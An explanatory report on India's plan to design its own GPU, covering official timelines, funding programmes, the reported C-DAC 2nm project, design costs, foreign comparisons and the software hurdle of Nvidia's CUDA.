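# India's plan for an indigenous GPU

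## What India has announced and how the target has moved

The Indian government wants Indian engineers to design a GPU so that AI work in the country depends less on imported hardware. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and GPUs are the main hardware for training and running AI models. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), said in an interview on 4 November 2026 that the project would need "approximately 24 months". Two days later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the government was still finalising the roadmap, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development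 in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026), published on 9 November, repeats Krishnan's target without adding a start date.

### What a GPU is, and who makes one

GPUs began as chips for drawing images, which means repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units working in parallel. This design suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because training and running them consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 gives a million answers, each the sum of a thousand products. No answer depends on any other, so the chip can work on thousands of them at once. Engineers call a GPU for this kind of work a general-purpose GPU, or GPGPU. "AI accelerator" is a broader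 term that also covers chips that do little besides AI calculations. The American company Nvidia had more than 80 per cent of the GPU market in early 2025, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025).

Designing a chip and making one are separate businesses. Designers decide what units the chip will have and how data will move between them, then write this in a hardware description language, which looks much like computer code. They test the description in simulation and turn it into a layout of billions of transistors, using electronic design automation (EDA) software. They then send the finished layout to a fab, the factory that prints it onto silicon. This step is called tape-out. Few designers own a fab. Nvidia, for example, relies on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. India could therefore have a GPU of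 its own design well before it had a factory able to make it.

The chips a fab can make depend on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means that more transistors fit in the same area and each uses less power. Indian chipmaking spans a wide range of nodes. The government's semiconductor programme started at 28nm to 110nm, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, a notice on the prime minister's website. A junior IT minister told parliament in March 2026 that start-ups with state support had sent designs as advanced as 12nm to TSMC, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch* describes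 a $200 million project for a 2nm GPU at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body.

### Three programmes, three budgets

Officials and newspapers have attached the GPU to three different programmes, the largest of which has about 28 times the budget of the smallest.

The programme named in 2025 press reports is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. That is about ₹104 billion (a crore is ten million), or US$1.21 billion according to *India-made graphics processing units (GPUs) to be tech demo-ready by 2025*, a notice from IBEF, a government trade-promotion body. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), gives the breakdown presented to parliament in December 2024. Computing capacity gets ₹4,563 crore, or 44 per cent. Start-up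 financing and an "innovation centre" for building AI models get a little under ₹2,000 crore each. The rest goes to skills (₹883 crore), applications (₹689 crore), datasets (₹200 crore), overheads (₹103 crore) and "Safe & Trusted AI" (₹20 crore).

None of these lines is for chip design. The computing line pays for access to existing GPUs. In 2024, PMIndia described a pool of 10,000 or more, assembled through public-private partnership. The pool had passed 45,000 by June 2026, according to *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a backgrounder from PIB, the government's press office. Start-up financing is for "deep-tech AI startups", and a firm designing an accelerator might conceivably qualify, though the cabinet's description mentions no hardware. Yet IBEF's notice places the Indian GPU, with production in 2029, under this mission. The ministry may have found money inside the mission later,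 or the reports may have confused the GPUs that the mission rents out with the GPU that India hopes to design.

The National Supercomputing Mission (NSM) is older and smaller. It began in April 2015 with ₹4,500 crore, or roughly $525 million at about ₹86 to the dollar, the rate behind IBEF's figure and the later sums here. It aims to give researchers supercomputers and make India self-reliant in building them. PIB's *National Supercomputing Mission Powers India’s Research Ecosystem with 37 Systems* (2025) says that MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology run it jointly, through C-DAC in Pune and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. By September 2026 it had installed 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), according to IANS's *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific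 research* (2026). The mission has a record of developing the hardware around the processor. C-DAC designed the Rudra servers and Indian firms manufacture them, but the processors and accelerators inside come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

In November 2026 Krishnan placed the GPU under Semicon 2.0, the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission. The cabinet had approved this phase in July 2026 with ₹1,27,500 crore, about $14.9 billion. The first phase had ₹76,000 crore, which went mainly on attracting factories. The second has six pillars, and chip design comes first, ahead of machines and materials, fabs, packaging, research and talent. Under the design pillar the government wants Indian firms to develop chips, whole systems and reusable blocks of chip design, and it says it has already identified building blocks for "strategic and commercial products". PMIndia's notice of the approval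 does not mention a GPU or divide the money among the pillars, so the total is a poor guide to what one chip might receive. The central budget for 2026–27 provided ₹1,000 crore, according to Construction World's *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 Accelerates Domestic Chip Capacity*. That is less than one per cent of the outlay the cabinet approved a few months later.

### The promises of 2025

Vaishnaw first spoke of the plan in January 2025, when he told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 at the World Economic Forum in Davos that India was exploring the possibility of its own GPU within three to five years (Storyboard18, 2025). The minister was firmer on 4 February, at a budget discussion in New Delhi. He said the government was working on three options, each starting from an existing open-source or licensed chipset, and that this approach "will be able to give us India's own GPU" in three to five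 years. On 6 March, at an event for the IndiaAI Mission's first anniversary, he shortened the range to three to four years. Outlook Business' *India to Have Own GPUs in 3 to 4 Years* reports that he also said the government was consulting experts on the chip, which suggests that the design work had not got far.

The most specific dates given in 2025 came from unnamed officials. On 15 May, two newspapers carried similar stories. In Business Standard, *Home-grown GPUs set for trials by year-end* (Aryan, 2025) cited government officials who expected the first Indian GPUs to be ready for technology demonstrations by the end of 2025. The officials wanted to judge the chips' technical readiness and commercial viability on work such as machine learning and scientific simulation. One of them expected the chips to be production-ready by 2029. In Mint, *India-made GPUs Ready for Trials Before End of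 the Year* (Das, 2025) cited two senior officials who said the chips would be GPGPUs and hoped they would eventually replace those of Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm in data centres and supercomputers. Because the stories appeared on the same day and neither named an official, they may well rest on the same briefing and should not be counted as two confirmations.

### Whether the demonstrations took place

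No public record shows that they did. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since a ministry can hold a trial privately and a "technology demonstration" need not involve a finished chip. Engineers often demonstrate a design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure to imitate another chip. But officials' later statements fit badly with a successful trial.

In August 2025, three months after the newspaper stories, the government gave parliament an account of the NSM's achievements. It covered servers, a network link called Trinetra and system software, but did not mention an Indian processor. On 3 December, the science ministry answered a member of parliament who had asked about chip design and a roadmap for AI processors and accelerators. The ministry said in *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (Department of Science and Technology,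 2025) that a roadmap for a second phase, NSM 2.0, was in development, and that under it an Indian processor was "being contemplated" with industry partners. The science ministry might not have known about a MeitY trial, but the two ministries run the NSM together, and a working GPU would have been the obvious thing to mention.

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave the next parliamentary answer for MeitY on 25 March 2026. He said that the government had started projects under the NSM to design processors, GPGPUs and accelerators. The designs use RISC-V, an open instruction set (the basic list of commands a processor can carry out) that anyone may adopt without a licence fee. This is the firmest official evidence that anyone in India is working on a GPGPU, but it shows only that work has started. Ten months earlier, anonymous officials had described chips that were almost ready to show.

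On balance, the demonstrations probably did not happen on the reported schedule, and an announcement from September 2026 is further evidence of this. Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026) reports that researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi announced what officials called the first "working, demonstrable" micro-GPU of Indian design. It also says that India imports all its GPUs. The team ran its design on a small FPGA and intends it for uses such as industrial control displays. It next plans a version with 8 to 16 cores and a move to a dedicated chip at 65nm, a node several generations behind those of current AI chips. The claim to be first would have been odd if a more powerful Indian GPU had passed a government trial nine months earlier, although universities like to claim firsts and the word "micro" leaves room for a larger GPU elsewhere.

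### From three to five years to 24 months

The table gives the date each statement implies, counting from the day it was made. Only the May 2025 row relies on unnamed sources.

| Date | Who | Timescale | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Vaishnaw | Three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Storyboard18 |
| 4 February 2025 | Vaishnaw | Three to five years | February 2028 to February 2030 | Daily Excelsior |
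| 6 March 2025 | Vaishnaw | Three to four years | March 2028 to March 2029 | Outlook Business |
| 15 May 2025 | Unnamed officials | Demonstrations in 2025, then production | Production-ready by 2029 | Aryan; Das (demonstrations only) |
| 3 December 2025 | Science ministry | None | None | Department of Science and Technology |
| 25 March 2026 | Prasada, for MeitY | None | None | TelecomTalk |
| 4 November 2026 | Krishnan | About 24 months | About November 2028 | Tom's Hardware |
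| 6 November 2026 | Vaishnaw | None; roadmap not final | None | Open Magazine |

The target appears to have moved less than the changing numbers suggest, because November 2028 falls within every range Vaishnaw gave in 2025. It drops the early end of those ranges, the first months of 2028, and the later dates they allowed. It is less clear whether the officials were all promising the same thing. Vaishnaw spoke of India having its own GPU, the unnamed official of a chip ready for production, and Krishnan of "the development of an indigenous GPU chip". These statements could fit a single schedule, with a first working sample in late 2028 and a chip ready for production in 2029. Krishnan named no process node or level of performance when he set the target, so a descendant of the IIT Delhi display chip could meet its literal terms.

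In January 2026, Vaishnaw also met staff from Nvidia, the company India hopes to depend on less. He wrote on X that they had discussed the "development of sovereign GPUs", according to Outlook Business' *Vaishnaw Discusses Manufacturing of Sovereign, High-End GPUs in India With Nvidia Officials*. In the post, he gave no date for a chip and did not explain what part Nvidia might play.

Krishnan's 24 months end in November 2028 only if the work began at about the time of the interview, and it may not have begun under Semicon 2.0. At the launch of the programme's application portal, Vaishnaw said that the roadmap was unfinished. The portal opened that day for the second, third and fourth pillars, but not for the first, design, where a GPU would naturally belong. The ministry could bypass the portal and commission C-DAC directly. It could also treat the RISC-V projects under the NSM as the same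 effort, in which case engineers had a head start of at least seven months by the time Krishnan spoke, but no official has publicly connected the two. If the 24 months start only when a roadmap is approved, a start in April 2027, when India's next financial year begins, would mean a chip in April 2029, just outside the range that Vaishnaw gave in March 2025.

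## The government's case: who would design the chip and how

Indian officials want an indigenous GPU mainly because they fear that other countries could stop selling India AI chips. Krishnan made this argument in New Delhi on 24 September 2026, about six weeks before he gave the 24-month target. Business Standard's *India must build chip capacity to guard against tech denial* (2026) quotes him as saying that "denial happens all the time" and that India had met "very recent instances" of it. He wanted India to have enough domestic capacity to carry on if a supplier country blocked an export. He also wanted India to be important enough in electronics supply chains to disrupt them in return, a stand-off he called "mutually assured disruption". He said friendly countries were a risk too, because their own supply chains are uncertain.

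Krishnan was speaking about electronics in general. An Indian GPU could keep Indian data centres running during an embargo, but it would give India little power over others unless foreign customers came to depend on it.

In 2025 an unnamed C-DAC official linked the GPU to a US measure from Joe Biden's presidency, telling reporters it had been "a wake-up call" because it showed that the US could restrict exports of advanced chips to India in a conflict. Outlook Business calls the measure an executive order, but the description better fits the AI Diffusion rule, a Commerce Department regulation of January 2025 that capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including India. The dates also fit, since Vaishnaw first spoke publicly of an Indian GPU at Davos about a week after the rule came out. But MeitY had been funding Indian processors under its Digital India RISC-V programme since 2022,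 so the rule probably extended an existing ambition to GPUs.

Ownership and price are also part of the case. Vellayan Subbiah of CG Semi, an Indian company building plants to package and test chips, wants to design them as well "so that we can own the (intellectual property) too", according to Free Malaysia Today's *India ready to rev up chipmaking* (2025). ThePrint's *Lack of an indigenous GPU is a stumbling block* gives a price range of ₹4.3 lakh to ₹1.46 crore or more (about $5,000 to $170,000) for a data-centre GPU in India.

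The C-DAC official also said the chips would go into C-DAC's own cloud servers and supercomputers, for researchers and start-ups to use. By December 2025 India had 6,000 of C-DAC's Rudra servers running in its supercomputers and another 1,500 in production, all with foreign processors and accelerators, according to the Department of Science and Technology. An Indian GPU could therefore be useful even if it couldn't beat Nvidia's on the open market. The state could put it into machines it already designs and pays for, and accept a slower chip in return for a secure supply.

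### Starting from an existing design

In February 2025, Vaishnaw outlined a plan to build the GPU on an open-source or licensed chipset. He did not name his three candidates, but he said the whole world had followed this approach, according to Rediff's *India to Develop Own GPU in 3-5 Years, 18,000 AI Servers Soon* (2025). Much of the industry has, and many phone chips contain graphics cores licensed from the British firms Arm and Imagination Technologies. But Nvidia and AMD, whose data-centre chips India hopes to replace, developed their own.

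Vortex, an open-source GPU from the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, is an example of such a starting point, though no official has said that India is using it. Its designers extended RISC-V, the open instruction set, with a handful of instructions that an ordinary processor does not need. A GPU core applies one instruction to several pieces of data at once, each in its own lane. If a program has to set every negative number to zero, only the lanes with negative numbers should act, so Vortex has instructions that switch lanes off and on again. Other instructions start new groups of lanes or hold a group until the rest reach the same point.

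In 2021 the Georgia Tech team fitted 32 Vortex cores onto a large FPGA, or reconfigurable test chip. With four lanes per core and 200 million steps a second, the design could do at most 25.6 billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can do more than a thousand times as many. Much of that gap comes from the FPGA, which runs more slowly than a dedicated chip and has room for fewer cores. A team starting from Vortex would have to close the rest of the gap itself.

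The designers would start with the core. For AI, they would add units that multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. They would then copy the improved core many times across the chip and build circuits to distribute tasks among the copies.

Memory often limits an AI chip more than arithmetic does. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 70 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte, and the chip has to read nearly all of it to produce each new word or part of a word for a single user. Memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second would allow fewer than two of these steps a second. The H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which allows nearly 48. Leading AI chips reach such speeds with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and the designers have to add the circuits that control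 it. They also need fast links between GPUs, because engineers split a large model across several chips that must exchange partial results many times for every word. Trinetra, a network C-DAC designed, connects servers, but GPUs inside one server need much faster connections.

Then the team has to verify the design. Engineers run test programs on a simulated chip and on FPGAs, and compare the results with what the instruction set requires. They try to find every serious fault before manufacturing, because fixing one later can mean changing the layout and waiting months for new chips. Once the design passes, they lay it out using a foundry's standard circuits and check that signals arrive on time before they tape out, or send the final layout to be manufactured. The standard circuits are specific to one process at that foundry, so a team that later moves to a smaller node has to repeat most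 of the layout.

The chip also needs software before anyone can use it. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch and never see the instructions that the hardware runs. The chip would need a compiler to translate their programs into those instructions, drivers to let the operating system send it work, and libraries with fast versions of common operations. Developers have written much of today's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, and an Indian GPU could not run that code unchanged. Vortex comes with a compiler for OpenCL, an open alternative to CUDA, so its adopters would already have some of this software.

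An existing design thus saves most of the work on the core, some of the work on software, and much less of the rest. A licensed core would probably save more than an open one, since the seller has usually tested it in real chips and may supply drivers. But the seller sets the terms and may have to obey a foreign government's export rules. India could change an open core however it liked, but would do more of the testing itself. The only official clue is Prasada's answer to parliament in March 2026, which suggests the open option because it described the GPGPU projects under the National Supercomputing Mission as RISC-V designs.

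C-DAC has already tried the licensed route with AUM, a central processor for supercomputers based on Arm's ready-made Neoverse V2 design. C-DAC is developing the chip with MosChip of India and Socionext of Japan, and has hired an Indian start-up, Keenheads Technologies, to manage the programme. MosChip says the arrangement lets the owners keep the rights to the chip's distinguishing features. TSMC is to make the chip on a 5nm node, according to the Indian website Cellit. The project shows that C-DAC can bring together a licensed core, commercial design partners and a foreign foundry, but not yet that this method produces a chip. The science ministry did not mention AUM when it answered parliament's question about Indian processors in December 2025.

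### The reported C-DAC project

The most detailed account of an Indian GPU is Das (2025), *India Eyes 2030 Date for Top-End GPU Line*, a June 2025 story from the newspaper Mint that Hindustan Times also carried. Citing four senior officials, three of them directly involved, it reported that engineers at C-DAC in Bengaluru had $200 million to develop a 2nm GPU by 2030. One official explained the choice of 2nm by pointing to Nvidia's published plans, saying that Nvidia's most advanced chips would reach 2nm by 2028 and that the best GPUs in general use would be at that level by 2030. The official said the Indian chip would match them "at a much, much lower cost". C-DAC would design the chip and then turn to TSMC to manufacture it, since India has no fab that can make such chips. The government aims to make 2nm chips in India by 2035, according to Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing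 by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0*.

Two other outlets retold the story with a figure for the saving, but they disagreed about what would cost less. Outlook Business reported that the project aimed to halve production costs. KNN's *C-DAC To Lead India’s First 2nm GPU Development By 2030* (2025) gives a retail price about 50 per cent below Nvidia's, which is far easier to believe. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after paying to make its products, so a GPU it sells for $30,000 costs about $7,500 to produce. A government body with the same production cost could sell at $15,000 and have $7,500 left towards the cost of design. Halving the production cost itself would be much harder, because C-DAC would be buying from the same foundry as Nvidia in far smaller quantities and would be unlikely to get a better price.

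Das also wrote that India would build the chip "from scratch", whereas Vaishnaw, the minister, had said four months earlier that the team would start from someone else's design. Journalists use the phrase loosely, and it may mean only that India had no GPU before. KNN added that officials planned to demonstrate an early prototype in late 2025, which matches the promise in the May newspaper stories. The May and June stories may therefore describe one programme, with a modest GPU first and the 2nm chip to follow.

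No named official has confirmed the $200 million, the 2nm node or the Bengaluru team. Other outlets' reports do not count as confirmation, because they draw on the same unnamed officials. Prasada's answer in March 2026 supports the general idea, since C-DAC helps to run the National Supercomputing Mission, but TelecomTalk's account of it gives no sum, node or designer for the GPGPU work. The science ministry's answer of December 2025 counts against the story, because it described an Indian processor as a possibility for the mission's next phase, six months after C-DAC was supposed to have received its money. It is also unclear which budget the money would come from. At ₹86 to the dollar, $200 million is about ₹1,720 crore, or 38 per cent of what the government set aside for the mission in 2015. The project may well exist in some form, but the claims about its scale and node come only from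 the newspaper's four unnamed sources.

The government has not named an industrial partner for the GPU. According to IBEF, MeitY planned to approach global chipmakers in the second half of 2025. Vaishnaw's meeting with Nvidia in January 2026 is the only such contact on record. The science ministry's answer mentioned "industry partners" without naming them. When IANS reported Krishnan's target in November 2026, it listed three Indian server makers, VVDN Technologies, Kaynes Technology and Avalon Technologies, but no company that would design the GPU.

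The most likely private candidate is Agrani Labs, a start-up that is developing a GPU for AI data centres. It has raised $8 million in a first round led by the investment firm Peak XV Partners, according to Outlook Business' *Agrani Labs Launches from Stealth, Raises $8M Seed*. That is 4 per cent of the sum reported for C-DAC. Agrani's founders come from Intel and AMD, and Vinod Dham, who led work on Intel's Pentium processor, advises them. The company is writing its own compilers and libraries, and it says it has built early versions of its hardware and software. Entrepreneur reports that it is also working with "government research bodies". These could include C-DAC, though neither organisation has said so.

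### What Indian engineers have designed so far

India's record is strongest in central processors. C-DAC's VEGA family of RISC-V processors ranges from simple 32-bit cores to more complex 64-bit ones, according to its website, VEGA Microprocessors. At least two chips that C-DAC developed under the RISC-V programme have been fabricated. Silterra made THEJAS32 in Malaysia, and the government's Semiconductor Laboratory made THEJAS64 in Mohali, in northern India. A third, DHRUV64, followed in December 2025, and C-DAC is working on two successors. PIB's *DHRUV64* (2025) describes it as a dual-core 64-bit chip running at 1 gigahertz, suitable for cars, factory equipment and 5G networks, but does not name the fab or the node. SHAKTI, from IIT Madras, dates from 2018 and is meant for defence and space. Krishnan's November 2026 interview also covered plans to sell VEGA and SHAKTI processors commercially,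 according to Tom's Hardware.

These projects have given C-DAC and IIT Madras people who can extend RISC-V, test a processor and take it through fabrication. Both are still far from an AI chip. DHRUV64 has two cores, while the H100 has nearly 17,000 arithmetic lanes that its designers had to keep supplied with data. The SHAKTI team has begun to look at AI accelerators. Bibhudatta Sahoo, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Technology in Rourkela, told ThePrint that this would be a "step towards a GPU-like co-processor". He added that nobody in India had yet designed a full GPU, and that Indian research mostly stopped at nodes of 28nm to 65nm.

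Start-ups have reached smaller nodes with help from the state. The government's Design Linked Incentive scheme gives them access to EDA tools and ready-made design blocks, and pays up to half the cost of a project, to a maximum of ₹15 crore (about $1.7 million). By March 2026 the companies it supports had taped out 16 designs, and foundries had made chips from seven of them. Some of the other nine may still have been in production. The most advanced design went to TSMC at 12nm, though Prasada did not say whether it was among the seven. The approved projects cover fields such as surveillance cameras, drone detection, electricity meters and satellite communications, and the published list does not include GPUs. With a limit of $1.7 million per project, the scheme probably could not have paid for one.

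IIT Delhi's micro-GPU is the only working GPU that an Indian team has publicly demonstrated, but it does not yet exist as a chip. Two master's students, Nammi Akash and M. Ravi Teja, led the work under two members of the electrical engineering department. Their design ran on a Spartan-7, a low-cost FPGA, and drew graphics under a program's control. The university has not announced a core count for this version, and the team is still looking for money to make the planned 65nm chip. Its intended uses include dashboards for electric rickshaws and navigation screens for small fishing boats, according to Webindia123's *IIT Delhi researchers develop first indigenously designed micro-Graphics Processing Unit* (2026).

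The researchers were also more careful than the officials who announced their work. They said that, as far as they knew, it was the first such GPU "from a university in India". That wording doesn't rule out an earlier one at C-DAC, so the announcement is weaker evidence than it seems that C-DAC had nothing to show in 2025.

### The talent argument

Supporters can answer that this short list understates what Indian engineers can do, because most of them work on other companies' chips. PIB puts India's share of the world's chip designers at 20 per cent. In June 2026 Vaishnaw said that the most advanced chips in the world, including Nvidia's and Intel's, "are all designed in India now". He added that more than 300 universities were teaching chip design, according to ANI's *India Designs World's Most Advanced Chips Including Nvidia* (2026). Four months earlier he had launched a 2nm chip from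 the American company Qualcomm, at an event meant to show Indian engineers' role in such designs. On this view India already has the skills for a GPU, and needs only to organise and pay for its own project.

The word "all" is an exaggeration, since Nvidia and Intel spread their design work over several countries and their Indian offices do part of it. The more important objection is that the foreign companies own the work. Engineers in Bengaluru who work on an Nvidia chip follow Nvidia's plans, and the company keeps the designs, the patents and the right to move the work elsewhere. The engineers cannot take its circuits or code with them to C-DAC. Outlook Business reported in 2025 that India held no GPU patents of its own despite its many designers. The government wants nearly half of the world's chip design to happen in India by 2029, but foreign companies could meet that target by hiring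 more engineers there, without India owning any more designs.

Engineers do, however, take their skills with them when they change employers, as Agrani's founders did. Someone who has spent years testing GPUs at AMD knows where such designs tend to go wrong. The talent argument is therefore good evidence that India could staff many of the steps in Vaishnaw's route, above all verification and layout, which take large teams. It is weaker evidence that India could find the architects, the much smaller group who decide what the chip will contain and how its software will use it. C-DAC would need some of these architects and would be bidding against Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm for them.

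## Can the chip be designed with this time and money?

The $200 million reported for C-DAC would probably pay for a modest GPU, but not for a 2nm chip that matches Nvidia's. A 24-month schedule is tight for the modest chip and unrealistic for the 2nm one.

### What the doubters have said

Bibhudatta Sahoo made the most direct case against the plan when he told ThePrint in 2025 that India lacked a full GPU of its own and research below 28nm. A team going from 28nm to 2nm would skip 16nm, 10nm, 7nm, 5nm and 3nm, each of which brought new layout rules and new ways for a design to fail. The objection applies to Indian institutions more than to Indian engineers. *Not Just Make in India, Chips Need to be Made by India* (Arun, 2025) describes a 3nm chip that teams in Bengaluru and Noida designed and taped out for a Japanese company.

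Detailed public assessments of the GPU plan seem scarce. Peddie's *India planning a GPU* relays the official timetable from 2025. Two Indian think-tank researchers have written about related questions, but neither estimates the chip's cost. Bhandari, at Carnegie India, argues in *Build, Not Buy* (2026) that India should build computing hardware as well as import it. But his main example is advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together, and some of the parts need only a 65nm process.

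Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, wants the government to support Indian firms that are developing accelerators. But Kotasthane's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) also calls full self-sufficiency in AI neither achievable nor desirable. An earlier Takshashila study, *An AI Hardware Ecosystem in India*, favoured chips for inference, which means running trained models. Such chips can be simpler than GPUs because they need to handle fewer kinds of calculation.

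### What a 2nm design costs

The best-known estimate comes from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy that puts the cost of designing a fairly large 2nm chip at $725 million, 3.6 times the sum reported for C-DAC. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* attributes about $314 million of this to software and $154 million to verification. Software alone would cost about one and a half times C-DAC's whole budget. The estimate doesn't include manufacturing. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives a price of $30,000 for each 2nm wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips.

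IBS's figure is probably too high for India. As Shilov points out, it assumes a company that owns no earlier designs, develops everything itself and uses no AI design tools. The research firm SemiAnalysis has accused other consultancies of exaggerating design costs. India plans to start from an existing chipset, which may save money, though how much is an open question.

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts the custom share of the code in most modern chips at 20 to 30 per cent. Designers reuse or license the rest. Without software, the IBS estimate is $411 million for hardware. If hardware costs were proportional to the amount of custom code, a team that wrote a quarter of it would spend about $103 million. This rough estimate favours India, because it treats the borrowed blocks as free and ignores the work of integrating them. Adding back the software still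 brings the total to $417 million. To stay within $200 million, C-DAC would have to cut the software bill by about 70 per cent.

Mistakes are also expensive at this level. A fab prints each layer of a chip using a photomask, which works like a stencil. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* prices a full set of masks at just over $1 million for 28nm, more than $10 million for 7nm and around $40 million for 3nm. A 2nm set would therefore take at least a fifth of C-DAC's money. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, as Wong and colleagues note, and each correction requires at least some new masks.

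### What newer chip companies spent

Actual spending is better evidence than a consultancy's model. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, is a useful comparison because it began recently and had to build both chips and software. Zhang Jianzhong, a former head of Nvidia's China business, founded it in 2020. CITIC Securities (2025), which managed its share sale, says it was registered on 11 June, while Caixin Global (2025) says it was founded in October.

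The figures below for 2022 to 2024 come from Moore Threads' audited accounts, *已审财务报表* (2025). Those for 2025 come from TrendForce's *Moore Threads Reportedly Turns Profitable in 1Q26 but Remains Loss-Making in 2025* (2026). All use a rate of 7.17 yuan to the dollar, the same rate used for the figures in Yicai's *Moore Threads to Raise USD1.1 Billion in Shanghai IPO*.

| Year | Sales | Research and development | Net loss |
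|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6 million | $156 million | $264 million |
| 2023 | $17 million | $186 million | $238 million |
| 2024 | $61 million | $190 million | $226 million |
| 2025 | $210 million | $182 million | $140 million |

At its 2024 rate of research spending, Moore Threads would have used up C-DAC's $200 million in less than 13 months. It spent about $714 million on research over the four years. That covered several chips, including graphics products that C-DAC may not want, so it is not the cost of developing one AI GPU. But according to Yicai, the company planned to spend $349 million of its share sale proceeds on AI training and inference chips alone, and by then it already had working designs to build on.

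Moore Threads' early progress gives supporters of India's plan some encouragement, because it shows that a new team can produce a GPU quickly. The company had products on sale in 2022, no more than two and a half years after it was registered. Competing with the leaders took far longer. KrASIA's *Moore Threads makes record IPO debut* cites a Bernstein Research estimate that the company had about 1 per cent of China's AI accelerator market in 2024. By April 2026 customers were using its S5000 card on a large scale. The card can do up to 1,000 trillion AI calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 could do with 16-bit numbers in 2022.

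Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, is the more hopeful precedent for India. It also began in 2020, and in early 2023 it introduced Atom, a chip made by Samsung on a 5nm process. By January 2024 it had raised about $210 million, almost exactly the sum reported for C-DAC. However, Atom is an inference accelerator, so its designers did not have to support the range of work expected of a GPU. Rebellions' experience suggests that a team with $200 million can build a useful AI chip at an advanced node if it limits the range of work the chip must do.

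India has given private chip designers much less support. The first phase limited funding to ₹15 crore per project, and C-DAC's reported budget is about 115 times that. A start-up could buy a 28nm mask set within the limit, but a 7nm set would cost about six times the limit. Private money has not filled the gap. According to the minister's figures in IANS's *Foundation of semiconductor industry laid in India* (2026), about 20 chip start-ups had raised some ₹800 crore between them by September 2026, or roughly $4.7 million each.

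The second phase may offer more money per project. Indian Infrastructure's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with a Rs 1.275 trillion budget outlay* lists the programme's aims for chip design but gives no limit per project. A new cap of, say, ₹150 crore would pay for a modest chip at an older node but would cover less than a tenth of C-DAC's reported budget.

### What fits into 24 months

A fab takes three to four months to make a batch of advanced chips. If officials want only a first sample by November 2028, C-DAC would have to tape out by about July of that year. A corrected version would require two fab runs, with time between them to find the faults and change the design. If that work takes four months, the first tape-out would have to come by about November 2027, a year after Krishnan's interview.

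A year is very little time for planning, design, verification and layout. Verification alone can take up to 70 per cent of the effort on a modern chip, according to Wong and colleagues. Even experienced companies can lose years after the first chips arrive. Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server processor in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, 28 months and six revisions later. Nvidia often needs less than a year for this stage, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its unusually thorough simulation and checking, but C-DAC would be trying to match that pace without the same tools.

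The work may also have started late. Arssh Kumar, a computer science student at Rutgers University in the United States, wrote in May 2026 that officials were still defining the project and comparing two instruction sets. *GPUs are not interchangeable in the way the public conversation suggests* (Kumar, 2026) gives no source for this, but the claim is consistent with Vaishnaw's statement six months later that the roadmap was unfinished.

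### Why users stay with Nvidia

A finished chip would still need developers willing to write programs for it. CUDA has been gaining users for well over a decade. Developers use it because the libraries are fast and someone has usually had the same problem before, and each new user adds to the available code and advice. For a company with working CUDA code, the savings from a cheaper chip have to cover paying engineers to move the code and check that the results are still right.

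When a researcher uses PyTorch to multiply two grids of numbers, PyTorch checks which chip holds the data and calls a routine written for that chip. On an Nvidia GPU, the routine comes from one of Nvidia's libraries. C-DAC would have to supply its own routines for this and the other operations that models use. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operations, though its developers have shown how to build them from about 250 simpler ones.

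Even a few gaps in this list can slow a program considerably. Suppose an Indian GPU could run 95 per cent of a program 20 times faster than the ordinary processor beside it, and left the remaining 5 per cent to that processor. The whole program would run only about 10 times faster, before counting the time spent copying data between the two. Many AI teams also write their own CUDA routines for the slowest parts of a model, and PyTorch cannot translate those for a new chip.

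One way round the problem is to make the new chip accept CUDA code. Bhandari thinks firms taking this approach have made it cheaper for customers to switch, though he adds that it is still early. AMD, which has far more money and customers than C-DAC, offers a translation layer called HIP that can run most CUDA programs on its GPUs. But according to Kumar, most analysts still see a wide gap between AMD's software and Nvidia's, especially for training large models.

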